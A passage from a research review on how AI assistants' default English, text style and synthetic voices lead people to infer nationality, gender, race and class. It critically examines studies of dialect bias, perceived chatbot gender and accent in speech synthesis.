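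It is less clear that token counts affect what a model writes. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found that Indian and Singaporean versions of a text took fewer tokens than the standard American version, but models don't write Singaporean English by default. Yang also found that nine models were less accurate on questions in African American English than on the same questions in standard American English. When the models processed the questions one character at a time, which bypasses the usual splitting into tokens, this gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so the splitting doesn't seem to have caused it.

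The probability a model assigns to a piece of text is more direct evidence. Nayeem and Rafiei compared sentences such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour", keeping only pairs in which both sentences had the same number of tokens. They tested five families of small and medium-sized models (Gemma 3, Ministral 3, Llama 3.1, StableLM 2 and Falcon3), each before and after post-training, for a total of ten versions. Every version assigned a lower probability to the British sentence in every pair, and the average gap was larger after post-training in all five families.

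In Llama 3.1, the gap in favour of American English grew from 0.189 to 0.264 per token after post-training, measured in natural logarithms. For a sentence of five tokens, the American version was e^(5 × 0.189) = 2.6 times as probable as the British one before post-training and e^(5 × 0.264) = 3.7 times as probable afterwards. In StableLM the gap nearly doubled. Nayeem and Rafiei say that they observed finished models and didn't isolate the cause. The test sentences also give the model no regional context, so a model that reliably wrote "colour" after "my neighbour's favourite" could get the same result as one that ignored such cues.

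This result is in some tension with the models' answers. DiAlign labelled 72% to 80% of the documents sampled from the six collections American, compared with 66% to 79% of the models' default answers. By that measure, the answers were about as American as the models' training text. The tension may arise because the earlier result is based only on spelling, while DiAlign mostly scores ordinary phrases, where the two varieties differ much less.

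### Englishes outside the pair

According to *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026), more than 80% of the world's 1.6 billion English speakers use something other than standard American English. The American–British scale still describes spelling fairly well in India, Nigeria and Singapore, where schools, courts and newspapers inherited British conventions. An answer full of American spellings departs from the local standard in these countries, as it does in Britain.

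DiAlign works badly for nearly everything except comparing American and British English, because it discards any sequence that is missing from either the American or the British books. The phrases most particular to Nigeria or Singapore are therefore the most likely to be removed before scoring. A Nigerian letter is scored only on wording that a British or American author could also have used.

Longer word lists would help only partly. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026), a study of what models remove when they rewrite people's texts, uses 108 markers of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. It found 624 instances in its collection, of which only 42% were distinctive words. The rest were matters of grammar or pragmatics, such as how people phrase requests. For now, "79% American" means American as opposed to British, but Nayeem and Rafiei suggest building reference collections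 from Indian or Nigerian news sites and institutions so that DiAlign could compare American with Indian English directly.

### Replies to people who write in other varieties

A default could also shift with the user's own English. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo with about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties: standard American and British English, and African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean English. They picked ten distinctive features of each variety, and two reviewers counted them in the messages and replies. For standard American English, the replies had 78% as many of these features as the messages did. The proportion was 72% for standard British English, 16% for Indian, 13% for Nigerian, 10% for Kenyan and 2% to 4% for the other five.

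The contrast is partly a result of which features were counted. Several of the "American" features, such as the "-s" in "that helps", appear in any standard English text, so almost any reply in standard English would include them. Similarly, eight of the nine British features that survived are also correct in American English. Spelling, however, shifted from British to American. Among the British messages, 45% had British spelling and 4% American; among the replies, it was about 5% and 33%. (The rest had no distinctive spellings.) For Indian English, British spelling fell from 59% to 9% and American rose from none to 36%. The British features therefore survived more because GPT-3.5's English overlapped with its British users' English than because it was matching them.

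How a model writes is separate from how it judges people who write differently. It could answer a Jamaican user in flawless standard English and treat that user either as an equal or as less intelligent. Fleisig and colleagues studied this treatment by asking native speakers to rate replies to messages in their own variety of English. The speakers rated replies to the eight other varieties as 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping and 15% more condescending than replies to the two standard varieties, and as showing 9% less comprehension. They also rated these replies as 10% more respectful, possibly because formal English sounds polite.

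The study tested GPT-4 only on imitating the user's style, so it doesn't show how much of each variety GPT-4 kept by default. When GPT-3.5 was told to match the user's style, raters found that its replies stereotyped more and showed less comprehension than its ordinary ones. GPT-4's imitations scored 10% higher than GPT-3.5's on comprehension and 18% higher on stereotyping. One Singaporean called an exaggerated reply in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, "slightly cringeworthy", while a Nigerian was glad that ChatGPT was "almost thinking and responding like people like me". Most raters lived in Europe and North America, and the messages ranged from letters to texts and Reddit posts, so small differences between varieties may not mean much.

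Both models are long out of date, but *Answering in the User's Variety* reports a similar test from October 2026. Researchers sent five deployed chatbots 100 requests, each written in standard American English and in several other varieties, and measured how far the replies shifted along with the requests. If a British request has five more British spellings per 100 words than its American version, and the reply to it has one more than the reply to the American version, the score is 1/5 = 0.2. A score of 1 means that the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means no shift. Phrases copied from the request don't count.

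| Chatbot | British spelling | African American English | Singlish | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

As in 2024, the chatbots hardly shifted at all toward African American English. They picked up some British spelling, but used far less of it than their users did. Surprisingly, they did shift toward Nigerian Pidgin, particularly the two Chinese chatbots. Pidgin may be different enough from English that a model replies in Pidgin, just as it would reply to French in French. The result doesn't carry over to Nigerian English, the variety that Nigerian professionals write. Ugwuanyi reports an experiment in which ChatGPT-4, asked to put an academic abstract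 into Nigerian English, filled it with elements of Pidgin.

Software produced the dialect requests by applying rules to standard sentences, so real users might get different replies. Still, the models can probably write African American English despite their near-zero scores for it. When asked to in the same study, OLMo-2-7B, an open model, used African American English features at 57% of the rate found in authentic texts, compared with about 1% when not asked. These results don't show whether speakers would want such replies without asking for them.

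### What American spelling shows about standpoint

American spelling is weak evidence of who made a model. DeepSeek's answers scored as American about as often as Llama's, and StableLM came from Britain with an American tokenizer. The training text's lean toward American English could by itself explain why a model writes "color". The spelling also doesn't show which readers would find the answer natural, since a student in Manila learns to write "color" too.

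Spelling is an even weaker guide to values, since changing the spelling in the wedding answer doesn't remove its reference to a county clerk. Switching the language setting to British English may make such a mistake harder to notice, because it removes the most visible sign that the advice assumes another country.

But standpoint also depends on who has to adjust an answer, so spelling matters somewhat. A pupil in Lagos or Leeds may lose a mark for writing "color", while a pupil in Ohio has nothing to check. The disadvantage is small each time, but it always falls on the same people.

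Some of the differences that Nayeem and Rafiei list affect meaning as well as spelling. The first floor is at street level in America and one flight up in Britain. An American reads 3/4/2026 as 4 March, while a British or Indian reader reads it as 3 April. The list also pairs "Department of Defense" with "Ministry of Defence", which are separate institutions in different countries. In such cases, an answer in the wrong variety of English can be factually wrong. Anyone auditing a model's cultural standpoint would learn more from how it handles dates, floors and government offices than from spellings such as "color", although spellings are much easier to count.

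## What kind of person do readers infer from an assistant's text?

Counting American spellings in an assistant's text doesn't show whether readers picture an American, or anyone at all. Researchers have mostly asked people about gender. Most people call ChatGPT male if they have to choose between male and female, but nearly all answer "neutral" if they can. There is a little research on race and almost none on nationality, class, age or education. Other researchers have used classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories such as "male" or "Democrat", but their results don't measure readers' impressions.

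### Male, if people have to choose

*ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female* (Wong and Kim, 2023) reports five studies with 1,552 participants, with analyses registered in advance. In four of the studies, participants watched a short video of a user typing requests and the early-2023 version of ChatGPT answering them.

| Study | Participants | What they saw ChatGPT do | Task | Result |
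|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 501 | Explain evolution, draft an email, help with code or summarise news | Choose male or female, or use an 8-point scale | 75% chose male; scale ratings leaned male |
| 2 | 201 | Explain Hegel's philosophy | Choose male, neutral or female, or use a 7-point scale | 93% chose neutral, 7% male, none female; scale ratings leaned very slightly male |
| 3 | 400 | Nothing (they read a one-line description) | Give ChatGPT a human first name | 81% of the gendered names were male |
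| 4 | 150 | Summarise a news article | Give ChatGPT a human first name | 85% of the gendered names were male |
| 5 | 300 | Summarise news or give emotional support | Use an 8-point scale | Ratings leaned male for the summary and female for the support |

In Study 2, 93% of respondents called ChatGPT neutral and 7% called it male. About 100 people answered this three-way question, so the 7% were about seven people. In the previous study, where people had to choose between "male" and "female", 75% chose "male". If the neutral group in Study 2 had been forced to choose and had picked at random, 53.5% of all respondents would have said male (7% plus half of 93%). To reach 75%, about 73% of the neutral group would have to pick male, since 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.73 ≈ 0.75. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different videos, but it suggests that few people think of ChatGPT as a man and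 that many find "male" the less odd of the two answers.

In Studies 3 and 4, people who had seen no output gave ChatGPT male names about as often as people who had watched it work, and the gap between 81% and 85% is well within chance. The most popular name was Chad, which sounds like "chat", but leaving out every name that starts with "Ch" hardly changed the result. Some participants in Study 3 may have used ChatGPT before or read about it. Even so, people don't seem to need its prose in front of them to think of it as male. This tendency may come largely from the idea of a clever computer program, in which case it is weak evidence about the default voice.

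Study 5 is better evidence that what people see ChatGPT do affects the gender they attribute to it. When the video showed ChatGPT comforting a user, only 31% of participants placed it on the male side of the scale. Average ratings were close to neutral in both conditions, about a third of a point to the female side for comforting and slightly more than that to the male side for summarising.

Wong and Kim suggest that people associate competence with men and warmth with women. They also consider a general tendency to see ambiguous things as male, such as the faces people see in kettles and electrical outlets, but this wouldn't explain the reversal. A third possibility is that men wrote most of the training text, but that can't easily explain why people chose male names without reading any output.

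The comforting video differed from the other in both task and wording. Viewers may have responded to the gentle phrasing, or to ChatGPT doing a job they associate with women. An experimenter could separate the two by having a chatbot give comfort briskly and summarise the news gently.

A more recent survey also found a slight male lean. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. Among those who used chatbots at least weekly, 46.6% saw them as ungendered, 25.1% as more male than female and 15.7% as more female than male. Most of these users relied mainly on text, and three quarters said they didn't change the tone settings, so their answers probably reflect something close to the default voice. Of those who saw chatbots as more male or more female, 62% chose male, compared with 74% across Wong and Kim's five pooled studies.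 The questions and participants differ too much to call this a decline.

In the October 2026 experiment by Fadaei and colleagues, people rated chatbots instructed to be "neither masculine nor feminine" at 2.73 on a scale from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine). The midpoint was 3, so this is also a small lean, toward masculine. The chatbots were also told to chat informally, like a person, which is quite different from how an assistant answers a question about weddings.

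### Race, with a label on the screen

For *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people in the United States who use chatbots as companions. During the interview, each participant set up a new companion by entering a name and choosing a race and a gender, which stayed visible next to the chat. The researchers prepared two versions of the companion, both based on OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano, and didn't tell participants which one they were talking to.

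Chatbot A had instructions to enact the chosen race and bring it up naturally. One of its replies began, "Growing up as an Asian woman, I've learned to balance gratitude with boundaries." Chatbot B had instructions to play a character with no specified race and not to claim or imply one, even if the user asked.

The great majority of participants preferred B, and only one preferred A. Participants called A's references to race "forced" or disorienting, and one found B more grounded. Some even thought B played the race they had chosen better. One participant liked that B didn't match traditional stereotypes of Black men, but another complained that B "was not trying to be culturally aligned at all".

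Wang and colleagues interpret this using the journalist Walter Lippmann's idea that people "define first and then see". Participants saw from the on-screen label who was speaking, and read the replies accordingly. This is decent evidence, from a very small group, that readers can find a race in text whose author was told not to express one. It can't show which race they would have found without a label, because everyone had already picked one. B wasn't using a default voice either, since it was instructed to show warmth, personality and opinions, and not to express a race.

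Most of the 12 said they had never assigned a race to their companions. One used Replika, an app whose companions have visible faces and skin tones, and said of them, "I just assume it's just a random avatar." Race may not come up for these users, or they may take one race as the ordinary case and so not notice it, as Marino argued about ELIZA. We can't tell from the interviews which explanation is right. A larger study could test this by showing B's replies to some readers with a label and to others without one, then asking the second group to describe the speaker.

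In the same paper, Wang and colleagues audited GPT-5-nano, Ministral-14B and Qwen 3.5-9B. They gave each model 300 personas that combined race, gender, income and age, and had it answer questionnaires on aggression and submissiveness as each persona. On an aggression scale from 29 to 145, the three models' average scores for Indigenous personas were within 5 points of each other, while those for White personas differed by 20.6 points. The researchers conclude that the models disagree about "what an unmarked persona looks like" and connect this to the argument that AI is White by default. But the prompts stated the White personas' race, as they did for every other persona. Testing that argument would have required personas with no stated race, whose scores could be compared with those of each racial group.

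### Nationality, class, age and education

No sizeable study appears to have had readers judge, from an assistant's ordinary answers, which country, class or generation the writer seemed to come from, so evidence about the default voice is fragmentary. The British experiment by Röttger and colleagues comes closest, but its chatbot was writing up other people's opinions.

*Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning* (2026) examines an AI agent called Phoenix that took part in group work. Most versions of Phoenix spoke, but one had no voice. The results for that version include a single participant who pictured a gender-neutral, 50-year-old human of unknown race. Across the study, people who thought of Phoenix as technology often declined to give it an age.

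The names chosen in Wong and Kim's naming task offer a little more evidence. Wong and Kim analysed them only for gender, but a name also suggests a country and a generation. Apart from Chad and its variants, the names that several people chose included Bob, Gary, George, Roger, Carl and Harold. Nearly all the repeated names are common in English-speaking countries, and quite a few sound like an older man's. This is weak evidence that people picture a middle-aged American or Englishman, because people tend to pick names they know, and the participants were about 40 on average. They might have given the same names to another product. Some names also have other sources, such as Hal, presumably after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Testing the idea would require a comparison, such as asking the same people to name a search engine, and participants from more than one country.

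People can infer more than gender from a short chat. One participant in Fadaei and colleagues' experiment described a chatbot prompted to be neither masculine nor feminine as a "straight sixth grade soccer mom just no real attitude at all". That description includes sexuality, age and family, and "soccer mom" also suggests the comfortable American suburbs. The questionnaire covered only how masculine or feminine the chatbot was. This is one remark from more than 5,000 conversations, so it doesn't show how often people form such detailed impressions.

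The most relevant work on class examines characters that researchers assigned to chatbots. In *The sociocultural roots of artificial conversations*, Rama and Airoldi (2025) conducted 39 interviews with ChatGPT, Gemini and Replika, asking them to impersonate people in different occupations, including humanities professors, computer scientists, hairdressers and construction workers. The study builds on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that taste in things like music and food follows class lines and helps maintain them. Bourdieu used the term habitus for the lasting habits and preferences people acquire from their social position. Rama and Airoldi found class-based patterns in the lifestyles and tastes the chatbots gave their characters.

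Wang and colleagues' audit found a related pattern using questionnaires. All three models made lower-income personas both more aggressive and more submissive than middle-income ones. Because these traits are nearly opposites, the researchers suggest that the models were expressing low status in general. In GPT-5-nano, race made little difference to aggression, but lower-income personas scored 13 points higher on it than middle-income ones. The researchers think the developers may have specifically reduced racial stereotypes and left class stereotypes alone.

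Both studies show that models associate class with certain tastes and behaviour and can produce them on request, but neither shows which class a model sounds like when nobody assigns it one. Researchers could extend Rama and Airoldi's design by asking a chatbot with no assigned occupation to recommend a restaurant, a present or a weekend away, then asking readers who don't know the source to guess the adviser's job.

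### What classifiers find in rewritten text

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied how polishing by a language model affects the clues a text gives about its author. For party, sex and age, they used speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, balanced across both parties, both sexes and four age groups. They trained several kinds of classifier to predict these traits from the speeches. Then they had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite the speeches, with neutral prompts such as "Rephrase the following text", and ran the same classifiers on the results.

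They took speeches that a classifier had originally labelled correctly and counted how its guesses changed after models rewrote the speeches. Changes from Republican to Democrat were more common than the reverse (d = 1.35), as were changes from younger to older (d = 1.09) and from female to male (d = 0.37). If the models had only blurred the traces of party, age and gender, changes in each direction would have been roughly equally common.

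The statistic d (Cohen's d) is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the numbers typically vary. Here the numbers are counts of changed guesses, which vary because the team trained the classifiers many times on different random splits of the data. As an invented example, suppose that in an average run 20 speeches change from Republican to Democrat and 6.5 change the other way, with a standard deviation of 10. Then d = (20 − 6.5)/10 = 1.35. Averages of 2 and 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1 would give the same d, though only a tenth as many speeches would have changed. So a d of 1.35, which counts as a large effect, means that changes to Democrat consistently outnumbered changes to Republican. It doesn't measure how much more Democratic the rewritten speeches sounded or what share of them changed sides.

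The classifiers weren't very accurate on the original speeches, and they were worse on the rewritten ones. On a measure where 1 is perfect, their score for party fell from 0.66 to 0.59, while random guessing would score 0.49. Their score for age fell from 0.35 to 0.26, barely better than the 0.24 expected from guessing. The age classifiers' lean towards "older" may reflect what a classifier predicts by default when most of the cues it uses are gone.

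*Secret Keepers* (Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives the same three values of d and the same test statistics, although it used Llama 2 where the later version lists Llama 3. The two papers therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmations. In the earlier version's results for gender, rewriting by GPT-3.5 and Gemini moved the guesses towards "male", while rewriting by Llama 2 changed them about equally in both directions.

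None of this shows what a reader would think. The classifiers were trained only on the speech of 710 politicians, from the 1870s to the 2010s. The parties changed a great deal in that time, so wording that a classifier links to Democrats may not sound Democratic to readers today. A classifier also has to choose one of its categories, while a person reading a polished speech may first think of an answer outside them, such as "neither", "a speechwriter" or "a chatbot".

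Sourati and colleagues describe the rewritten texts as often resembling the writing of older, male, politically liberal people with lower empathy. This description combines results from separate groups of writers. The findings on party, sex and age come from members of Congress, while those on empathy come from essays by 57 online workers. No classifier judged all of these traits together, as a reader might.

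The study does show that a request for better grammar or a simple rephrasing can shift a text's statistical traces in a consistent direction. Researchers could easily test whether people notice the shift by giving readers the original and rewritten speeches, unlabeled, and asking them to guess the speaker's party, sex and age.

### "It just sounds like an AI"

Many users would say that these studies miss the obvious, because an assistant's text sounds like an AI or like corporate prose, not like a man or an American. The evidence suggests this is mostly right as a description of what people consciously believe about a chatbot. Almost everyone in Wong and Kim's second study chose "neutral" when they could, and "ungendered" was the most common answer among regular users in Britain. Most of the companion users whom Wang and colleagues interviewed hadn't given their chatbots a race.

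But people can recognize an AI and still perceive something human in it. In Enock and Margetts's survey, only 12% of regular users said their interactions felt "not at all" human-like, while about 45% chose "slightly", 36% "moderately" and 5% "completely". Everyone in Wong and Kim's fifth study knew they were watching ChatGPT, yet their ratings of it moved from slightly male to slightly female when it comforted someone. The task should not have affected the ratings if they perceived only an AI.

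It's less clear how much these associations matter. People could probably agree on whether a hammer is more masculine than a teapot, but that doesn't change how they treat hammers. Wong and Kim measured only the association, not whether it affects how much users trust an answer or feel it is meant for them.

"Corporate prose" also implies a kind of person. Readers think of the writer of help pages and human resources emails as someone with a degree and an office job who writes the standard language carefully and keeps their opinions to themselves. A reader who says that an assistant sounds corporate may therefore be placing it by class and education, even if no particular face comes to mind. This part of the reply supports the idea of an implied speaker more than it undermines it.

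Readers may not separate sounding American from sounding like an AI, because many people learned what an AI sounds like from ChatGPT, an American product that writes mostly American English. For a reader in Lagos, "it sounds like an AI" and "it sounds American" could describe the same impression, and a questionnaire that allowed only one of those answers would miss part of it.

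## What social identity do listeners hear in a spoken assistant?

A written answer can avoid revealing its author's sex and home town, and most people who read ChatGPT's text call it neutral when given that option. A spoken answer needs a voice, which has a pitch, an accent and a quality such as breathiness or creak. Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, write that spoken language "unavoidably encodes social identity" in ways that writing doesn't, though listeners sometimes get that identity wrong.

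Listeners need very little sound to form an impression. In *The Time Course of Person Perception From Voices*, Lavan (2023) played 618 British listeners recordings of 100 people saying "ah", cut to between 25 and 800 milliseconds. The listeners agreed well about age and gender after only 25 milliseconds. Agreement about how educated, posh or professional the speakers sounded grew more slowly, but by 400 milliseconds it was above 0.67 for all nine qualities in the study, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Lavan did not measure whether these impressions were accurate. The recordings came from a German database, so how posh an "ah" sounded to a British listener may have had nothing to do with the speaker's class.

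The 0.67 also applies to ratings averaged over groups of 22 to 36 people. If two individual listeners agree at a level r, the average ratings of two groups of k listeners agree at kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With k = 28, an r of about 0.07 is enough to produce 0.67, so a group's average rating can be stable even when any two of its members barely agree.

People also infer a speaker's identity from a voice when they aren't given a list of answers to choose from. In *The Sound of Silencing*, Ross, Markl and colleagues (2026) had 15 people describe the speakers of short synthetic clips in their own words. Of 150 descriptions, 119 mentioned sex or gender, 88 accent or place of origin, 82 age, and 33 race or ethnicity. Similar evidence is still missing on whether readers infer a place of origin from an assistant's text.

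### Four American Siris

From 2013 to 2021, Apple's assistant Siri offered American users one male and one female voice. In April 2021 Apple added two more, and people testing them said on Twitter that the new voices sounded Black. *Siri, you've changed! Acoustic properties and racialized judgments of voice assistants* (2023), by the linguist Nicole Holliday, reports a survey from that month, when few people could have known the new voices. The 485 listeners, all living in the United States, heard the four voices read the Rainbow Passage, a standard text in speech research, and chose a race, age band and region of the country for each voice.

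| Voice | Called Black | Called white | Region | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the old male voice) | 3% | 73% | Midwest or Northeast | Mostly 26–35 |
| 2 (new) | 37% | Slightly more than 37% | Northeast (37%) | 26–35 or 36–45 |
| 3 (new) | 42% | Slightly more than 42% | Southeast (32%) | 26–35 (50%) or 18–25 (37%) |
| 4 (the old female voice) | 1% | 78% | Midwest or Northeast | 26–35 (56%) |

The Twitter users were partly right. Listeners called the new voices Black far more often than the old ones, but slightly more listeners called each new voice white than Black. The listeners' own race, age and region made no significant difference. However, only about 34 of them were Black, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect of race.

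Listeners also rated each voice's friendliness, competence, professionalism and funniness. Most ratings were high, but they rated Voice 3 less competent, less professional and funnier than the others. Holliday combines the results into a picture of a young Black man from the Southeast who is funny but not very capable, a stock figure in American media. But the results come from separate questions, and only 32% of listeners chose the Southeast, so at most 32% can have had this whole picture in mind. If the choices of region, race and age were unrelated, the share who made all three would be 0.32 × 0.42 × 0.37, or about 5%. The true figure is probably in between.

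It's also hard to say that race caused the lower ratings. Voice 2 sounded Black to nearly as many people but wasn't rated as low, and Voice 3 also sounded younger and more Southern. A better test would compare the competence ratings from people who called Voice 3 Black with those from people who called it white, because both groups heard the same voice.

To find out which sounds might prompt the racial judgments, Holliday measured 34 features of voice quality and used a type of regression that drops features that add little to the prediction. The two most important features were average pitch and H1–A3. H1–A3 is the strength of the voice's lowest harmonic minus that of a harmonic near its third resonance, and it tends to be higher in breathy voices. Listeners more often judged voices with lower pitch and higher H1–A3 to be Black.

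However, pitch and breathiness distinguish different pairs of voices. Voice 2, which Holliday treats as female, averaged 155 hertz against 210 for Voice 4, but the two were about equally breathy. The male voices, 1 and 3, had similar pitch, but Voice 1 was less breathy, and listeners found it the least friendly of the four. With 34 measurements and only four voices, at least one measurement was likely to match the ratings by chance. Holliday calls the analysis exploratory. A guise experiment that changed only the pitch of one voice would be much more convincing.

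### Asking a machine for a competent voice

Apple chose its voices, whereas some newer systems generate a voice from a written description. Ross and colleagues at the universities of Edinburgh and Essex tested one such tool, made by ElevenLabs, and presented the results at CHI 2026, a conference on human–computer interaction. They used the prompt "a voice that sounds", followed by one of ten adjectives. Five suggest status (competent, confident, educated, intelligent, professional) and five suggest what linguists call solidarity, or social warmth (considerate, friendly, kind, polite, warm). No prompt mentioned gender, race or country.

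The researchers ran each prompt three times to produce 30 voices. They had each voice speak a neutral scientific fact and cut the recordings to two or three words. Sixty native English speakers who had grown up in the United States or Canada each heard ten clips. They chose the speaker's age, gender and race from lists and described the accent in their own words. The researchers sorted these descriptions into six groups: US, UK, Asia, Europe, other and unidentified.

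Most listeners heard a man in 26 of the 30 voices, including all 15 status voices. The four exceptions were the three "kind" voices and one "friendly" voice. More than half of listeners called the speaker white for 28 voices. Listeners mostly heard 18 voices as American and nine as British, and disagreed about the other three.

Ross and colleagues conclude that the system disproportionately produces white, male, American- or British-accented speech when asked to convey competence and other positive traits. The bias towards men was significantly stronger for the status words than for the other set. Accent didn't differ significantly between the two sets, and listeners heard slightly more non-white speakers in the status set. So there is little sign that the tool links competence in particular with whiteness or America. All three "educated" voices sounded British, as did all three "polite"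 ones.

Every prompt in the experiment included an adjective, and none of the adjectives were unflattering. If "a voice that sounds lazy" also produced voices that sounded like white American men, the most likely explanation would be that such voices dominate the training recordings. If it produced other voices, the adjective would explain more of the result. Ross and colleagues offer both explanations and leave the choice between them to later research. Developers may not know the mix of accents in their own data, because very few speech datasets have accent labels, according to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026).

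The count of American voices may be a little low, because the "unidentified" accent group included answers such as "none" and "fluent". A North American who hears no accent has probably heard one close to their own.

### Voices labelled Indian, African or Australian

Users can often choose a non-American voice from a menu, but its label may be wrong. Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *It's not a representation of me*, tested 58 ready-made English voices from ElevenLabs and Speechify. They recruited 307 people online and kept 250, excluding those who failed an attention check or whose accent didn't match the voices they were due to hear. Each person listened to five voices labelled with their own accent, without knowing this, and chose the accent they heard from a list of five. The table shows the percentage who chose the labelled accent.

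| Label | Speechify | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| American | 98 | 100 |
| British | 90 | 82 |
| Australian | 81 | 0 |
| African | 78 | 10 |
| Indian | 67 | 12 |

Most listeners who disagreed with a label heard an American or British speaker instead. No Australian listener thought that an ElevenLabs "Australian" voice was Australian. The team tested the voices in 2024, and the company may have improved them since. Listeners also rated how natural and intelligible the voices were, which is the usual measure of quality, and these ratings didn't differ significantly between accents. Such ratings wouldn't necessarily have revealed the problem, because an "Indian" voice could score well by sounding like a clear and pleasant American one.

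"African" is a broad label too. Speechify's African voices represented Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania, while ElevenLabs offered only Nigerian ones. A Kenyan who recognised a Nigerian accent could only tick "African", so even the 78% doesn't mean people heard someone from their own country.

For a separate part of the study, Michel and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the second half of 2024. Many felt that American and British accents dominated the voices they heard. One African participant concluded that "maybe they were not meant for us". Another said that a familiar voice gives "a sense of belonging". The team found some interviewees through its own contacts, so the interviews don't reliably show how common these feelings are.

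The paper's title comes from an Indian participant describing a voice assistant with an Indian accent. The voice had what everyone recognises as an Indian accent, but it didn't sound like the participant's own speech, and having only one such option sometimes felt like mockery. So the participant used the default voice. A company that counted such choices might conclude that Indian users prefer an American voice, even though some chose it to avoid a caricature.

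Others liked losing some of their accent. The team made a synthetic copy of each interviewee's voice, and several people said Speechify's copy had neutralised their accent. A few thought they might use a copy to give a presentation at work, and aspired to sound like the polished, less accented version. They may have been right about how colleagues would react, which is a reason not to treat their preference as proof that the accent is neutral.

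### "Too American"

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. It joked with staff and giggled in a bubbly female voice. Many people were impressed, some found it flirtatious, and others objected that it sounded too American. The game designer Giuseppe Navarria complained of "that annoying American vocal fry", a low, creaky sound often heard at the end of a phrase. The technologist Bart Stewart also heard vocal fry, which he called "hideous West Coast".

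A few posts can't show how common this reaction was. Complaints about vocal fry are also weak evidence of a reaction to nationality, since Americans complain about it too, especially when young women use it. The word "American" in the posts still shows markedness. Holliday's listeners, all in the United States, placed the Siri voices by region, age and race, while someone who speaks another variety of English first notices that a voice is American.

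GPT-4o's writing was mostly American too, but a reader can overlook the spelling "color" more easily than a listener can ignore an accent in every word. The voice also made its manners more obvious, and the giggling and eager warmth probably made it sound more American to some listeners.

The same complaint returned in early 2025, when the company Sesame released a demonstration of two very lifelike voices. One Reddit user objected that the voice sounded American rather than English. Another, who mentioned not being from the US, said that it interrupted constantly and didn't understand them even when they put on an American accent. The cause may have been poor speech recognition and bad timing, which would annoy American users too. But a user outside the US could also put these problems down to the product being made for someone else.

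By September 2024 OpenAI offered nine English voices, seven North American and two British. The menu listed each with a name and a few words about its personality, such as "Easygoing" for Arbor, which has an accent from south-east England. A user in Lagos or Pune could choose a personality but not a local accent.

### Attempts at a neutral voice

*Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (Pinhanez, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes a synthetic voice that IBM meant to sound like an educated, professional African American woman with no regional accent. IBM built it from recordings of an African American speaker whom African American focus groups had chosen. When crowdworkers in the United States had to give the voice a race or ethnicity, 62% of the judgments were "White" and 27% were "Black or African American". For a comparison voice based on a white woman, the figures were 85% and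 2%.

Crowdworkers chose "Can't tell" in only 5 of 1,444 judgments, but this exaggerates how sure they were, because they want to finish the task. The identity they assigned also depended on which sentence they heard. The IBM voice spoke ten different customer service sentences, and the share of people who called it Black ranged from 11% for one sentence to 84% for another.

The result fits Marino's argument about ELIZA, that people hear the dominant group in language with no obvious markers. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) applies a similar idea, the "white listening subject" of linguists Jonathan Rosa and Nelson Flores, to speech technology. But the United States is mostly white, so people who were guessing might have picked the largest group anyway.

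Gender has received more attention. Men's voices average roughly 100 to 120 hertz and women's 200 to 220, and listeners find the range from about 145 to 165 hard to classify. Siri's Voice 2, at 155, falls within that range, though Holliday didn't ask about gender. Engineers can also shift the resonances of the vocal tract, which are lower in most men. *Generating Multilingual Gender-Ambiguous Text-to-Speech Voices* (2022) calls such voices "gender-ambiguous" because listeners assign the gender. The best-known example is Q, which its makers presented as genderless. Two of its producers say that half of about 4,500 people rated it ambiguous and the rest split evenly between male and female.

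In *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants*, Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022) ran a more careful test with 343 German speakers. They adjusted the pitch and resonances of one synthetic voice to make male, female and ambiguous versions, and presented each as an assistant called Kim, a name that German speakers give to both sexes. Kim talked about airplanes, penguins or love. Participants rated the voice from 1 (male) to 5 (female), with 3 meaning "neither" or "I cannot judge".

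**A voice can be neutral on average while most listeners hear a gender in it.** The ambiguous voice averaged 2.82, close to the neutral 3, but only 20% of listeners chose 3, while 46% leaned towards male and 34% towards female. Their impressions were weaker than those of the plainly male and female voices, with about a quarter of listeners choosing 1 or 5, compared with around 90% for the other voices.

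Participants who thought Kim's topic was feminine also tended to hear Kim as more female. The randomly assigned topic had no significant effect on the gender they heard, so people who heard a woman may have then decided that the subject was more feminine. Older participants heard a slightly more female voice, while participants' own gender made no difference. *Voice gender diversity*, a review, found that transgender and non-binary listeners judge voices differently from other listeners in some studies and similarly in others.

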